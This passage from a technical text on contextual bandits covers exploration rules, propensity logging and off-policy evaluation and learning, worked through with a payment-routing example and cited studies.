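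When the model and context fully determine a rule's choice, as they do under greedy choice, the propensity is 1 for the chosen action and 0 for the others. An analyst can't use such propensities to correct for the actions the system didn't take. Randomised rules give usable propensities, but only for actions with a probability above zero.

### When a poor action improves

The table at the start of this section assumes accurate predictions, which favors the rules that avoid D. Suppose D's true success rate rises to 93% while the model still predicts 60%. D is now the best action, and taking A for a whole generation produces 3,000 fewer successes than taking D. The model's predictions are unchanged, so epsilon-greedy still collects 1,000 rows for D and inverse-gap weighting still collects 166.

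The standard error of a success rate p measured from n rows is √(p(1 − p)/n). For D's observed rate, that is about 0.008 with 1,000 rows and 0.020 with 166. Either sample is more than enough to show that 60% is wrong. But to switch actions, the system must also learn that D is better than A, and D's success rate is only 0.03 higher. That difference is 3.7 standard errors with 1,000 rows but 1.5 with 166, so the chance that D's observed rate falls below 90% is about 0.01% with 1,000 rows and about 7% with 166.

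This doesn't make epsilon-greedy the better choice. A 7% chance of losing 3,000 successes costs about 200 on average in the following generation, while inverse-gap weighting saves 276 successes in every generation with the original success rates. But two complications count against the smaller sample:

- If the model also learns from older rows, its prediction for D rises more slowly. With equal numbers of old and new rows it would be about 76.5%, and inverse-gap weighting would then collect about 365 rows for D in the next generation.
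- D may improve only for some cases. If it improves for a tenth of all payments, epsilon-greedy collects 100 relevant rows and inverse-gap weighting about 17. The standard errors are then 0.026 and 0.062, so neither log can reliably show that D is better than A, and the smaller one is nearly useless for the purpose.

Softmax at a temperature of 0.005 collects no rows for D and would lose 3,000 successes in every generation. Thompson sampling would do the same, because its posterior probability that D is inferior is already close to 1. UCB1 would eventually try D again, but with 1,000 old rows for D its bonus grows so slowly that this would take more than 10¹⁹ decisions.

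A simple remedy is to give every action a minimum probability. If inverse-gap weighting gives each action at least 0.5% of the decisions, C and D get 500 rows each and the regret rises from 144 to about 245. The chance of wrongly ranking D below A falls from about 7% to about 0.4%. Che and McInerney mention that companies commonly set minimum exploration rates so that they have enough data to evaluate other policies.

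### What the comparisons found

In *A Contextual Bandit Bake-off*, Bietti, Agarwal and Langford tested many of these rules on the converted supervised datasets described earlier. Of these datasets, 525 had one correct label per row, five had several correct labels, and three had graded losses. They trained linear models on one row at a time and scored each rule by the average loss of the actions taken during learning.

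They tested two more elaborate methods, RegCB and Cover-NU, alongside epsilon-greedy, bagging and a purely greedy method. The optimistic version of RegCB is an upper-confidence-bound method. It considers every model that fits the log nearly as well as the best one, and takes the action with the most favourable prediction from any of them. Cover-NU trains several policies in turn, rewarding each for picking actions that the earlier ones rarely pick, and then randomises among their choices.

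The researchers chose each method's settings on some of the datasets and tested the methods on 330 others, counting a win only when the difference was statistically significant. The table shows wins minus losses. Each comparison has two columns because the researchers scored each label in two ways, either −1 for correct and 0 for wrong, or 0 for correct and 1 for wrong.

| Method | Against greedy (−1/0) | Against greedy (0/1) | Against epsilon-greedy (−1/0) | Against epsilon-greedy (0/1) |
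|---|---|---|---|---|
| RegCB | +7 | +64 | +68 | +120 |
| Greedy | – | – | +54 | +52 |
| Cover-NU | −10 | +17 | +57 | +75 |
| Bagging | −50 | −36 | +17 | +19 |
| Epsilon-greedy | −54 | −52 | – | – |

RegCB did best and epsilon-greedy did worst under both codings. Greedy choice came a close second with the first coding but fell behind Cover-NU with the second, so its strong result depends partly on a technical detail unrelated to exploration. It also depends on the settings. When the researchers picked the best settings separately for each dataset, Cover-NU came first, although it also had the most settings to adjust. With the first coding, it beat greedy choice on 93 more datasets than it lost.

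Several features of the test favour greedy choice. Of the 525 single-label datasets, 404 have only two actions. On the 89 held-out datasets with at least three, greedy choice still beat epsilon-greedy by 18 datasets but lost to Cover-NU by 6. The datasets also don't change over time, so there is no benefit in exploring to detect whether a poor action has improved. Counting wins can also make small differences look large. On a web-search task with graded losses, the average loss was 0.794 for RegCB, 0.798 for greedy choice and 0.807 for epsilon-greedy.

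The score doesn't measure how useful the log is, and epsilon-greedy's log gave much better estimates of how a very different policy would perform. The study doesn't cover softmax or SquareCB, but Li and colleagues tested versions of both, adapted to batch retraining, in the marketing-email simulation described earlier. With only two context features, carefully tuned versions of both beat greedy choice, even when the greedy system used early stopping. Epsilon-greedy explored so inefficiently that it could reduce the reward. In the full simulation, exploring made little difference.

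Evidence from Pinterest also suggests that exploration data modestly improves the next model. Hao and colleagues trained their model with and without exploration data, keeping the total amount of data constant. The version trained with exploration data improved one standard measure of ranking accuracy by 0.171% over having no creative-selection model, while the version trained without it improved the measure by 0.164%. A test on ordinary production traffic may understate the benefit, because that traffic contains few of the versions that the system rarely shows.

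### Why the rankings differ

Recent studies disagree most sharply about Thompson sampling. Zhou and colleagues simulated problems without contexts, in which the system updated its estimates after every decision. With five actions and 5,000 decisions, they found the following average regrets when the success rates were spread evenly between 1% and 99%:

| Rule | Average regret |
|---|---|
| Greedy | 218 |
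| Epsilon-greedy, ε = 10% | 178 |
| UCB1 | 141 |
| Thompson sampling | 27.1 |
| Regularised greedy | 20.1 |

The greedy method's poor result fits the theory in the previous section, since there are no contexts to supply natural variation. Reducing epsilon-greedy's exploration over time can make it perform worse. Zhou and colleagues tried a schedule in which ε falls as 1/t, which gives only about eight random choices in 2,000 decisions. On one set of two-action problems, its average regret was 43.5, compared with 21.2 when ε stayed at 10%.

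The winning rule is greedy but starts with optimistic estimates. It ranks actions by (successes + α)/(N + β), where α and β stand for imaginary successes and trials, so the system drops an action only after repeated poor results. With α = 10 and β = 0 in the running example, the system would drop D after about 33 trials, C after 100 and B after 500, losing about 30 successes in total. Zhou and colleagues' approximation gives about a 0.6% chance that it would settle on B instead of A, which adds about 12 to the expected regret. The total of about 42 is a tenth of the regret of epsilon-greedy at 4%. But after the first few hundred trials the log would contain nothing new about the rejected actions, and the choices would have no usable propensities.

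Che and McInerney found almost the opposite for Thompson sampling when results arrived in batches. They simulated recommendation problems using two sets of film ratings, with 5, 10 or 15 new items and 500 or 5,000 users. In one MovieLens setting, with ten items and 5,000 users in ten equal batches, average regret per user was 0.312 for Thompson sampling and 0.227 for epsilon-greedy with the best of five constant rates, picked in hindsight. Choosing items uniformly in the first batch and greedily afterwards reduced average regret to 0.114.

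That simple schedule failed when the first batch was too small. In a version with 500 users, only about ten of them in the first batch, its regret was 0.625, worse than Thompson sampling's 0.547. A method that recalculated the rate of uniform exploration after every batch had a regret of 0.320. It beat Thompson sampling in all 36 settings that Che and McInerney tried.

The number of unknowns probably explains much of the disagreement. Zhou and colleagues' system had to learn five success rates and could update its estimates thousands of times. Che and McInerney's had to learn 128 coefficients for each item, or 1,280 for ten items, and could update its estimates at most ten times. Those estimates remained uncertain, so Thompson sampling kept exploring widely when it should have been using what it had learned. A payment processor that retrains a large model in batches is closer to the second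 case, so tests with constant updating are a poor guide to how a rule will perform there.

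## Recording choices so that later policies can be judged

Analysts can use an exploration rule's probabilities later only if the system logs them correctly. They can then estimate how a new policy would have performed without having to deploy it. They can also reuse the same data to evaluate any number of policies, including ones devised after the system collected it.

### What each row must hold

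| Field | What to store | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The feature values the model saw when it chose | Analysts judge a new policy on values that have since changed |
| Available actions | Every action allowed at that moment, and ideally those the rules removed | The new policy may pick an action that was impossible |
| Chosen action | The action the exploration rule picked | The reward has nothing to attach to |
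| Propensity | The probability of the chosen action, and preferably of every available action | Nobody can correct exactly for uneven choice |
| Model version | An identifier for the model and the rule's settings | Nobody can reproduce the decision |
| Override | Whether anything replaced the chosen action, and with what | The propensity belongs to an action that never happened |
| Key and reward | An identifier that links the decision to its later result | Results go missing or join the wrong decision |

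Agarwal and colleagues measured the damage from several logging errors using one day of data from the MSN news site. They put an error into the training part of the log, trained a policy on it, and compared the policy's estimated performance on that data with its performance on correct test data. Without an error, the two figures differed by at most 5%.

| Error | Ratio between the two figures |
|---|---|
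| Default values replace 20% of browsing histories | 1.2 |
| Clicks on the two most popular articles arrive before the others | 1.3 |
| Users' demographic features disappear | 2.4 |
| Overrides change 10% of actions but not their propensities | 3.0 |
| A feature marks the chosen action | 8.7 |

The last error is the worst because the model learns to rely on a feature that doesn't exist until after the decision. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* warns of a similar slip, in which the propensities themselves end up among the features. The logging software can avoid the error about early clicks by waiting the same length of time for every result, as it did on MSN, where the wait was ten minutes.

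Overrides can produce impossible estimates. Suppose the epsilon-greedy system in the running example picks A for 1,000 payments, a business rule switches them to D, and the log stores D with its usual propensity of 0.01. The log then has 2,000 rows for D instead of 1,000, and propensity weighting gives D an estimated success rate of 120%.

The simplest remedy is to apply the business rules before the random choice, so that they remove the forbidden actions and the policy chooses among the rest. *Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot* (Karampatziakis, Kochman and colleagues, 2019) describes rebuilding Microsoft's support chatbot this way. Some rules were essential, such as connecting a user to a human agent on request. Others, such as preferring scripted dialogues to support articles, were only guesses by the original developers, and exploration could test them.

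The chatbot also logs candidates that the rules removed. Analysts can use this log to estimate the effect of a later version of the rules that forbids more actions. If a later version allows more, they can see where the new actions would be available but not how well they would work. *Extending Open Bandit Pipeline to Simulate Industry Challenges (2022)* adds that business rules can leave some actions with very small or zero propensities, which careful logging cannot fix.

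The randomization itself can also fail. The chatbot seeded its random-number generator with the user's identifier and the query, so that a user who repeated a question would get the same answer. Then the identifier was suddenly missing from a large share of the data, and offline estimates stopped matching live results. Users without an identifier who typed the same query would all get the same supposedly random action.

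One way to catch such faults is to add up an action's propensities over all decisions and compare the total with the number of rows where that action was taken. Under epsilon-greedy at 4%, B should have about 1,000 rows, give or take 60, so a log with 1,200 is faulty.

### Estimating the value of a policy that never ran

Suppose the target policy takes action a in context x with probability π(a|x), and the action's true average reward there is m(x, a). The policy's value V is the average over contexts of Σ_a π(a|x) m(x, a). The propensity-weighted estimate of V from n logged rows is

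V̂ = (1/n) Σ wᵢrᵢ, where wᵢ = π(aᵢ|xᵢ)/pᵢ

and pᵢ is the propensity in row i. A row counts for more if the target policy takes its action more often than the logging policy did.

Agarwal and Kakade (2019), in *Off-policy Evaluation and Learning*, show why this works. In context x, the logging policy takes action a with probability p(a|x), and the row then contributes m(x, a) × π(a|x)/p(a|x) on average. Averaging over the logging policy's choices gives

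Σ_a p(a|x) × [π(a|x)/p(a|x)] × m(x, a) = Σ_a π(a|x) m(x, a).

The propensities cancel, which leaves the target policy's value. For "always D" under epsilon-greedy, each of the 1,000 rows for D has a weight of 1/0.01 = 100 and every other row has a weight of 0. About 600 of the D rows are successes, so the estimate is 600 × 100/100,000 = 0.60. Under inverse-gap weighting, D has about 166 rows, each with a weight of 604, and the expected estimate is the same.

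The cancellation requires overlap, meaning that p(a|x) must be above zero wherever π(a|x) is. Without overlap, the formula still produces a number, but it counts the missing cases as failures. If a greedy log contains 100,000 rows, all for A, the estimated success rate of "always D" is 0. In the split log described earlier, A was never used on foreign cards. If A succeeds on 90% of domestic cards, the estimated success rate of "A for every card" is 45%, regardless of how A would have done on foreign cards.

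### How precise the estimate is

With overlap, the estimate is right on average, but it can vary a lot. For rewards of 0 or 1 and no contexts, its variance is

(1/n) [Σ_a π(a)² m(a)/p(a) − V²].

For a policy that always takes one action, this simplifies to (m/p − m²)/n. For "always D" under epsilon-greedy, it is (0.6/0.01 − 0.36)/100,000, or about 0.0006. The standard error is the square root of that, 0.024.

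The table also covers the self-normalised estimate, which divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n.

| Target policy | Epsilon-greedy, plain | Inverse-gap, plain | Epsilon-greedy, self-normalised | Inverse-gap, self-normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Always B | 0.030 | 0.019 | 0.010 | 0.007 |
| Always C | 0.028 | 0.040 | 0.013 | 0.018 |
| Always D | 0.024 | 0.060 | 0.015 | 0.038 |

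The inverse-gap weighting log gives a more precise estimate for B, the most likely replacement for A, while the epsilon-greedy log gives more precise estimates for C and D. Even a standard error of 0.060 is small enough to show that D is much worse than A, but it would be too large to judge a policy that used D only for the few payments it might suit. Giving every action at least 0.5% of the decisions, as suggested earlier, would cut that error to 0.035.

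The plain estimate is less precise because it also depends on how many rows each action happens to get. If D gets 1,050 rows instead of 1,000, its estimated success rate rises by about 5%. Even if D always succeeded, the plain estimate under epsilon-greedy would have a standard error of 0.031, while the self-normalised estimate would have a standard error of zero because every row for D would be a success. The self-normalised estimate is slightly biased, but the bias shrinks as the log grows.

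The plain estimate also depends on how engineers code the reward. Estimating B's failure rate of 12% and subtracting it from 1 reduces the standard error under epsilon-greedy from 0.030 to 0.011. Counting failures is therefore better for actions that usually succeed.

Agarwal and Kakade also describe the doubly robust estimate, which starts from a model's prediction of the reward. Where the target policy's action matches the logged one, it adds the prediction error divided by the propensity. The estimate is right on average even if the model is wrong, provided the propensities are correct and the analyst fits the model on different rows. If the model predicts a 50% success rate for D instead of 60%, the estimate still averages 60%, with a standard error of 0.016. If the model predicts zero for everything, the estimate is the same as the plain one.

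### Effective sample size

A log's size says little about its precision when a few rows carry most of the weight. The effective sample size,

n_e = (Σ wᵢ)²/Σ wᵢ²,

is the number of equally weighted rows that would give an equally precise average. Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, derives it by assuming that the weights are fixed and every row has the same variance. For "always D", it is simply the number of rows for D, about 1,000 or 166 out of 100,000.

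Karampatziakis and colleagues give an example with 20 actions and epsilon-greedy exploration at 10%. The target policy chooses the logging policy's preferred action half the time and a random action otherwise. When the two policies disagree, the target's action has a propensity of 0.1/20 = 0.005, so a row where the logged action matches the target's has a weight of 200. The effective sample size is about 1% of the log, or 1,000 rows out of 100,000.

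The chatbot team responded by dropping epsilon-greedy. Their existing system ranked the candidate answers but didn't give them comparable scores, so the team assigned each rank a fixed weight and chose answers with probability proportional to those weights. This crude non-uniform exploration gave much tighter estimates for newly trained policies. The evidence comes from two versions of a production system rather than a controlled test, and it concerns policies that choose among plausible answers. It doesn't contradict the *Contextual Bandit Bake-off*, where epsilon-greedy's log was better for evaluating a very different policy.

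A large effective sample size can be misleading. Suppose the target policy takes A half the time and D half the time, but D's propensity is one in a million. A log of 100,000 rows will probably contain no D at all. All its rows then have the same weight of about 0.5, so the formula gives an effective sample size of 100,000. Yet the plain estimate is 0.45, while the policy's true value is 0.75. The average weight of about 0.5 reveals the problem, because it should be close to 1.

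*Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) criticises the formula more generally. The formula ignores the rewards, so it gives the same figure whether or not the heavily weighted rows matter to the result. The figure never falls below 1, even when the estimate is useless, and it never exceeds n, even though a well-designed log can be more informative than n rows from the target policy.

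### Designing the logging policy

Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, ask which propensities minimise the mean squared error of the plain estimate. This error is the sum of two parts:

Bias² = (Σ_x Pr(x) Σ_{a: p(a|x)=0} π(a|x) m(x, a))²

Variance = (1/n) Σ_x Pr(x) [Σ_{a: p(a|x)>0} π(a|x)² m(x, a)/p(a|x) − (Σ_{a: p(a|x)>0} π(a|x) m(x, a))²]

Actions that the logging policy never takes cause the bias, and actions it rarely takes cause most of the variance. More rows reduce only the variance. In a small log, dropping a very rare action can lower the total error because its few rows would have very large weights. Douglas and colleagues prove that including an action is worthwhile whenever its propensity exceeds 1/(m(x, a) × (n Pr(x) + 1)). For D in the running example, this threshold is about 0.000017, which corresponds to fewer than two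 expected rows.

Minimising this error alone can lead to a useless design. A log with none of the target policy's actions always gives an estimate of zero, which has no variance at all. Douglas and colleagues therefore require overlap in their main results:

| What the designer knows | Best propensities |
|---|---|
| Neither the target policy nor the rewards | Uniform |
| Only the rewards | Proportional to m/(c + m²), where c makes them add up to 1 |
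| Only the target policy | The same as the target policy's |
| Both | Proportional to π√m |

The first three minimise the worst possible error. Uniform choice is best when the designer knows nothing, because the target policy with the largest error always takes the action with the smallest propensity, and equal propensities make the smallest one as large as possible. In the running example, a fully uniform log has standard errors of only 0.005 for "always B" and 0.0045 for "always D", but collecting it means 10,500 fewer successes.

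Knowing the success rates hardly changes that design. The second formula gives about 27% of the decisions to A, 27% to B, 25% to C and 21% to D, which still loses about 9,300 successes. Knowing something about the target policy can reduce that loss much more.

Only the term Σ π²m/p in the estimate's variance depends on the propensities p. A designer who knows both π and m can minimize it by making p proportional to π√m. At that point π²m/p² is the same for every action, so shifting probability from one action to another no longer reduces the variance. High-reward actions get extra rows because a failure adds zero to the estimate whatever its weight, while a success with a large weight can change the estimate a lot.

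Douglas and colleagues illustrate this with two actions that succeed 90% and 10% of the time. If the target policy takes the better action 90% of the time, the best logging policy takes it about 96% of the time. If the target policy takes it only 10% of the time, the best logging policy takes it 25% of the time. In both cases, the variance is about 24% lower than from running the target policy itself. The logging policy also succeeds more often, 87% of the time instead of 82% in the first case and 30% instead of 18% in the second. *Robust Data-Collection Policy Learning for Low-Variance Online Policy Evaluation (2026)* credits earlier work with showing that a designed policy can similarly beat the target policy in reinforcement learning more broadly.

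These shares are best only for the plain estimate. For the self-normalised estimate, Owen's variance formula gives best shares of about 78% and 22% instead of 96% and 25%. A log designed for the plain estimate would contain too few rows for the worse action if analysts later used the self-normalised estimate. If the target policy always takes the same action in a given context, the best logging policy is the target policy itself.

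Designers often expect to evaluate several policies, and for that case Douglas and colleagues replace π with the square root of the average of π² over the possible targets. Suppose the eventual target has a 90% chance of being "always A", a 9% chance of being "always B" and a 1% chance of being "always D". The best log then gives A about 71% of the decisions, B 22% and D 6%. Even an unlikely target gets a share well above its probability, because an estimate based on a handful of rows would be very poor.

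### When the predicted rewards are noisy

In practice, designers have only a model's predictions of the rewards. If they treat these as exact, an action with an underestimated reward gets too few rows and its successes get excessive weights. Douglas and colleagues recommend shrinking each prediction towards the average for its context:

adjusted prediction = (1 − s) × prediction + s × average.

The best s is the variance of the prediction errors divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the true rewards across actions. Designers can estimate it from held-out rows as 1 − Cov(prediction, reward)/Var(prediction). If the covariance is 0.003 and the variance of the predictions is 0.004, s is 0.25, so a prediction of 60% in a context with an average of 80% moves a quarter of the way to the average and becomes 65%.

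In a simulation with 1,000 contexts, 1,000 actions and 50,000 rows, this adjustment gave a lower error than running the target policy, at every noise level tested. The derivation assumes that prediction errors average zero. That assumption is doubtful for a model trained on a greedy system's log, where underestimates tend to persist.

### When 1,000 rows were worth 100,000

Douglas and colleagues simulated a single context with 10,000 actions. The best action succeeds about 10% of the time, and each later action's success rate is 99% of the one before it. The target policy chooses evenly among the ten best actions. A personalized logging policy chooses evenly among the ten that look best according to noisy predictions, and a uniform one chooses evenly among all 10,000. Estimates from 1,000 rows of the personalized log were about as accurate as estimates from 100,000 rows of the uniform log.

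The uniform log does badly because only one row in 1,000 records an action that the target policy would take. A log of 1,000 rows therefore has one useful row on average. An estimate from a single useful row is 0 if the action failed and 1 if it succeeded, while the true value is about 0.095. A log of 100,000 rows has about 100 useful ones.

The comparison assumes that the target policy favours the same kind of action as the logging policy. For a target outside the personalized policy's ten actions, the personalized log would give an estimate of zero, however many rows it had. Even for the intended target, overlap fails if the noisy predictions miss any of the ten best actions. Missing three would make the estimate about 30% too low. The personalized log's advantage also depends on the huge number of actions. With four actions, as in the running example, a quarter of the rows in a uniform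 log are useful for evaluating any policy that always takes the same action.

Another of their simulations compares simple logging rules for designers who can't deploy the theoretical optimum. The target policy chooses evenly among the 200 best actions. A logging policy that also chose evenly among a fixed number of top-ranked actions did best, and the ideal number was close to 200. Making propensities proportional to a power of the predicted reward did nearly as well. The best softmax setting had a mean squared error about 50 times as high, because softmax gave some of the target policy's actions very small propensities. The best rule again closely resembles the target policy, so the result supports matching the logging policy to the expected targets rather than preferring that rule in general.

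### Combining logs from several models

A log usually spans several generations, each with its own propensities. Suppose analysts evaluate the policy "always D" using one log of 100,000 rows from epsilon-greedy and another from inverse-gap weighting. If each row keeps its own propensity, the combined estimate has a standard error of 0.032, compared with 0.024 from the epsilon-greedy log alone. The combined estimate is worse because the few rows with a weight of 604 add more noise than information.

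Owen recommends dividing by the average propensity across all the logging policies. For D, this is (0.01 + 0.00166)/2, or about 0.0058, so every row for D has a weight of about 172 and the standard error falls to 0.023. This requires knowing how likely each model was to take the action in contexts another model handled, which is a good reason to keep old model versions. *Adaptive Budgeted Data Acquisition for Robust Off-Policy Evaluation from Multiple Loggers (2026)* notes that research on combining logs has so far treated the number of rows from each logging policy as given rather than chosen.

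### When nobody recorded the propensities

Averaging over models also makes it possible to use some logs that have no propensities. If a system always takes A on Monday and always takes D on Tuesday, its choices aren't random on either day. But if both days have equally many decisions and the same mix of cases, the combined log looks as if the system had chosen each action with probability 0.5. Strehl and colleagues build a method on this idea:

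1. Fit a regression that estimates p̂(a|x), the share of decisions in context x over the whole period in which the system took action a.
2. Choose a small threshold τ and give each row a weight of 1/max(p̂(a|x), τ).
3. Add up the weighted rewards of the rows where the target policy would have taken the logged action, and divide by the total number of rows.

The threshold stops rare actions from getting very large weights, but it makes the estimate too low for policies that use them. If D's true share is 0.01 and τ is 0.05, the estimate for "always D" averages 0.12 instead of 0.60. Strehl and colleagues consider this the safer error, because a policy can't look good just by choosing actions that the log hardly covers.

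That protection depends on p̂ being accurate. If an action's true share is 0.02 but the regression estimates it as 0.01, and τ is at most 0.01, the estimated value doubles. The theory also assumes that the mix of cases and their rewards stay the same throughout. If the system took A on weekdays and D at weekends, an analyst could not use the log to separate the effect of the action from the effect of the day.

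Strehl and colleagues tested the method on 64.7 million visits to Yahoo!'s front page, where the site had chosen news articles uniformly at random. The random data gave them a reliable value for a simple target policy. They selected the rows that matched the choices of LinUCB, an upper-confidence-bound rule for linear models, and estimated the same value from those rows alone. The estimates were reasonably accurate for a wide range of τ, but too high when τ was very small. Treating the selected rows as if their articles had been chosen uniformly at random gave an estimated click rate 2.4 times that of random choice, when the true ratio was below 1.7.

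A second test used a month of real advertising logs with about 880,000 advertisements and no recorded propensities. With τ set to 0.01, the estimated click rate was 1.93% for a policy trained with the method and 1.54% for random choice among the advertisements the system had shown in similar contexts. The deployed system's actual rate was 2.13%, so the test didn't show that the new policy was better, though the method tends to underestimate click rates.

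An ordinary supervised fit did far worse. Its policy would have picked none of the advertisements in the 8,373 clicked examples that Strehl and colleagues checked. They found the advertisements it did pick implausible, which suggests that the score of zero did not come from finding good advertisements the system had never shown.

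## Retraining on unevenly explored data

Supervised learning can still work on an uneven log, though it failed badly in Strehl and colleagues' advertising test. In the running example, epsilon-greedy at 4% logs 97,000 rows for A and 1,000 for D. A model that keeps a separate success rate for each action gets both right on average. Its estimate for D is less precise because it has fewer rows, with a standard error of 0.015 compared with 0.001 for A.

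### When an unweighted fit is sound

On a large log, a supervised fit with squared error minimises the following sum, plus some noise that no model can predict:

Σ_x Σ_a Pr(x) p(a|x) [f(x, a) − m(x, a)]²

Here f is the model's prediction, m the true average reward and p the propensity. If the model can represent m exactly, setting f equal to m makes every term zero, whatever the propensities are. An unweighted fit is therefore sound under three conditions:

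- The model can represent the true average rewards.
- The log records the features that influenced the choice of action.
- Every context and action pair that the new policy needs occurs in the log.

To see the first condition fail, suppose a system has two actions, B and C, and two equally common types of customer. The logging policy gives B to 95% of type 1 customers and 5% of type 2 customers.

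| Customer type | B's success rate | C's success rate | Rows for B | Weight of each B row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 80% | 47,500 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 50% | 80% | 2,500 | 20 |

A model that ignores the type estimates B's success rate at 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.88, although the true average over all customers is 0.70. It therefore rates B above C. A greedy system would give B to everyone and get 70,000 successes in 100,000 decisions, whereas C would have produced 80,000.

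Weighting each row by the inverse of its propensity makes each type count as 50,000 customers. The estimate for B falls to 0.70, and the system switches to C. But the best policy gives B to type 1 and C to type 2, for 85,000 successes. No weighting can produce that policy, because a model that ignores the type treats all customers alike. Adding the type as a feature produces it without weights. The unweighted fit then estimates B at 0.90 for type 1 and 0.50 for type 2, with a standard error of only 0.01 for type 2.

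Weighting also raises the standard error of B's average from 0.0015 to 0.0054, because the 2,500 rows from type 2 now carry half of the total weight.

Giving B to everyone would at least expose the error, since B would succeed only 70% of the time in the next log. As described earlier, an underestimate can last under a greedy system. If 95% of B's rows came from type 2, the model would estimate B's success rate at 52%, and the system would instead choose an action that succeeds 60% of the time.

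### Unrecorded reasons and untried actions

Suppose the system used the customer type when choosing, but engineers didn't store it. Even a perfectly flexible model will estimate B at 0.88. If the system logged its propensities of 0.95 and 0.05, weighting by them still gives 0.70. Estimating the propensities afterwards from the stored features doesn't help, because the system chose B in half of all decisions, so every row would get a weight of 2 and the estimate would stay at 0.88.

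Users' own choices can cause a similar problem. Chen and colleagues describe a survey that collected ratings of randomly selected items and compared them with ratings of items users had chosen themselves. Users tended to rate items they liked, and they were more likely to rate particularly good or bad ones. Because a user's opinion of an item affects whether the data includes a rating for it, recording more features may not be enough to correct the bias.

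Reweighting the log can't show how well an action works if the system never tried it. Suppose a fifth action, E, has no rows. The log would be the same whether E's success rate was 95% or 5%, so any method that relies only on the log will produce the same policy in both cases. *Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (Swaminathan and Joachims, 2015) notes that unlimited data doesn't solve this, and that a more random logging policy isn't always better to learn from, because what matters is how well it explores the actions with good results.

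A model can still predict E's success rate by assuming that E resembles other actions. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (Aouali, 2026) develops such a method for actions that share a hidden structure. The learned policy's expected shortfall from the best policy shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of rows in the log, even if the log doesn't cover every action. This guarantee depends on the assumed structure, and a log without E can't show whether E fits it.

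### Class imbalance and poor coverage

Class imbalance means that one outcome is much more common than the other, as when 90% of payments succeed. Poor coverage is a different problem, in which some combinations of context and action have few or no rows. An action that succeeds half the time has balanced outcomes, but if it was tried only on domestic cards, its data are little help in predicting how often it would succeed on foreign ones.

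Imbalance alone does no harm if the model predicts probabilities and the log contains enough of the rare outcome. An action with a 99% success rate has about 1,000 failures in 100,000 rows, and the standard error of its estimated success rate is 0.0003. In 100 rows it has about one failure, which is too few to tell 99% from 97% without collecting more rows for that action.

Duplicating rare outcomes or giving them extra weight, a common treatment for imbalance, can make exploration worse. If each failure in the running example counts nine times, the predicted success rate falls from 90% to 50% for A and from 88% to 45% for B. A still ranks above B, but the gap grows from 0.02 to 0.05, so inverse-gap weighting with γ = 2,000 would collect about 940 rows for B instead of 2,273. Balancing the outcomes separately for each action would be even worse, because every prediction would become 50%.

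### What weighted training costs

A weighted fit minimises

(1/n) Σ ℓ(rᵢ, f(xᵢ, aᵢ))/pᵢ,

which on average equals the error that the model would have if every available action counted equally in every context. The cost in precision depends on how uneven the propensities are. The table applies the effective sample size formula from the previous section to the whole fit.

| Logging policy | Largest weight | Effective sample size of 100,000 rows |
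|---|---|---|
| Fully uniform | 4 | 100,000 |
| Epsilon-greedy, ε = 4% | 100 | 5,300 |
| Inverse-gap weighting, γ = 2,000 | 604 | 1,900 |

Inverse-gap weighting loses fewer successes than epsilon-greedy during data collection, but weighting the fit reduces precision more with its log. In the running example, a weighted fit would lose precision for no benefit, since unweighted averages are already correct. A weighted fit is worthwhile when the model is too simple to fit different kinds of case equally well, or when the propensities depend on something missing from the log.

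### Clipping and self-normalisation

Engineers can also skip the reward model and search directly for the policy π with the highest propensity-weighted estimate, (1/n) Σ wᵢrᵢ, where wᵢ is the weight defined in the previous section. This search can select a policy because of an error in its estimate. For example, if the objective is instead to minimise the estimated failure rate, a policy that avoids every logged action gets a perfect score of zero. Swaminathan and Joachims therefore require a reward coding that gives such a policy the worst possible score, such as 1 for success and 0 for failure. As the previous section showed, counting failures gives more precise estimates for a policy fixed in advance, but it is unsafe in a search over policies.

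The search also tends to pick policies with noisy estimates. In the epsilon-greedy log, A is the better action, but the plain estimate is much noisier for "always B" than for "always A", so B's estimate is higher in about 25% of such logs. Comparing the two actions' ordinary averages would give the wrong order in only about 3%.

Clipping replaces wᵢ with min{M, wᵢ}, which limits large weights much as Strehl and colleagues' threshold does. For "always D" under inverse-gap weighting, setting M at 100 cuts the standard error from 0.060 to 0.010, but the average estimate falls from 0.60 to 0.10. Swaminathan and Joachims suggest setting M near the ratio of the largest propensity to the smallest. That ratio is 97 for epsilon-greedy and 586 for inverse-gap weighting, so their rule hardly clips anything in this example. *Offline Policy Learning with Weight Clipping and Heaviside Composite Optimization*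 (2026) derives a formula for the threshold that minimises the mean squared error. Because this threshold changes with the policy, it doesn't have to be tuned separately during the search.

The self-normalised estimate from the previous section is Σ wᵢrᵢ / Σ wᵢ. Adding a constant to every reward raises the estimate by that constant, so it doesn't change which policy looks best. *Counterfactual Learning of Stochastic Policies with Continuous Actions* (2020) reports that self-normalisation worked better than clipping in practice. In simulations in *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025), self-normalisation reduced the error when some weights were very large, but in other settings it made little difference or slightly increased the error.

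In training, self-normalisation can reward a policy for choosing actions the log doesn't cover. In the split log described earlier, domestic cards got A or B and foreign cards got C or D. Suppose A succeeds on 90% of domestic cards and C on 70% of foreign cards. The policy "A for domestic, C for foreign" gets an estimate of 0.80, but "A for every card" gets 0.90 because the foreign cards drop out of both sums. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) describes the same problem for continuous actions, where a policy can raise its score by choosing actions at or beyond the edge of the range the logging policy covered.

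The average weight of 0.5 would again reveal the problem. *Counterfactual Learning of Stochastic Policies with Continuous Actions* also recommends rejecting an estimate if its effective sample size is below 1% of the log. That rule can be too strict for a large log. It would reject the estimate of "always D" from inverse-gap weighting, even though the 166 useful rows are enough to rule out D as a replacement for A.

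### Doubly robust estimation

The doubly robust estimate from the previous section can reduce the noise without the bias that clipping causes. For a policy that picks one action π(x) in each context, Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, write it as

(1/n) Σ [ r̂(xᵢ, π(xᵢ)) + 1{aᵢ = π(xᵢ)} (rᵢ − r̂(xᵢ, aᵢ))/p̂ᵢ ],

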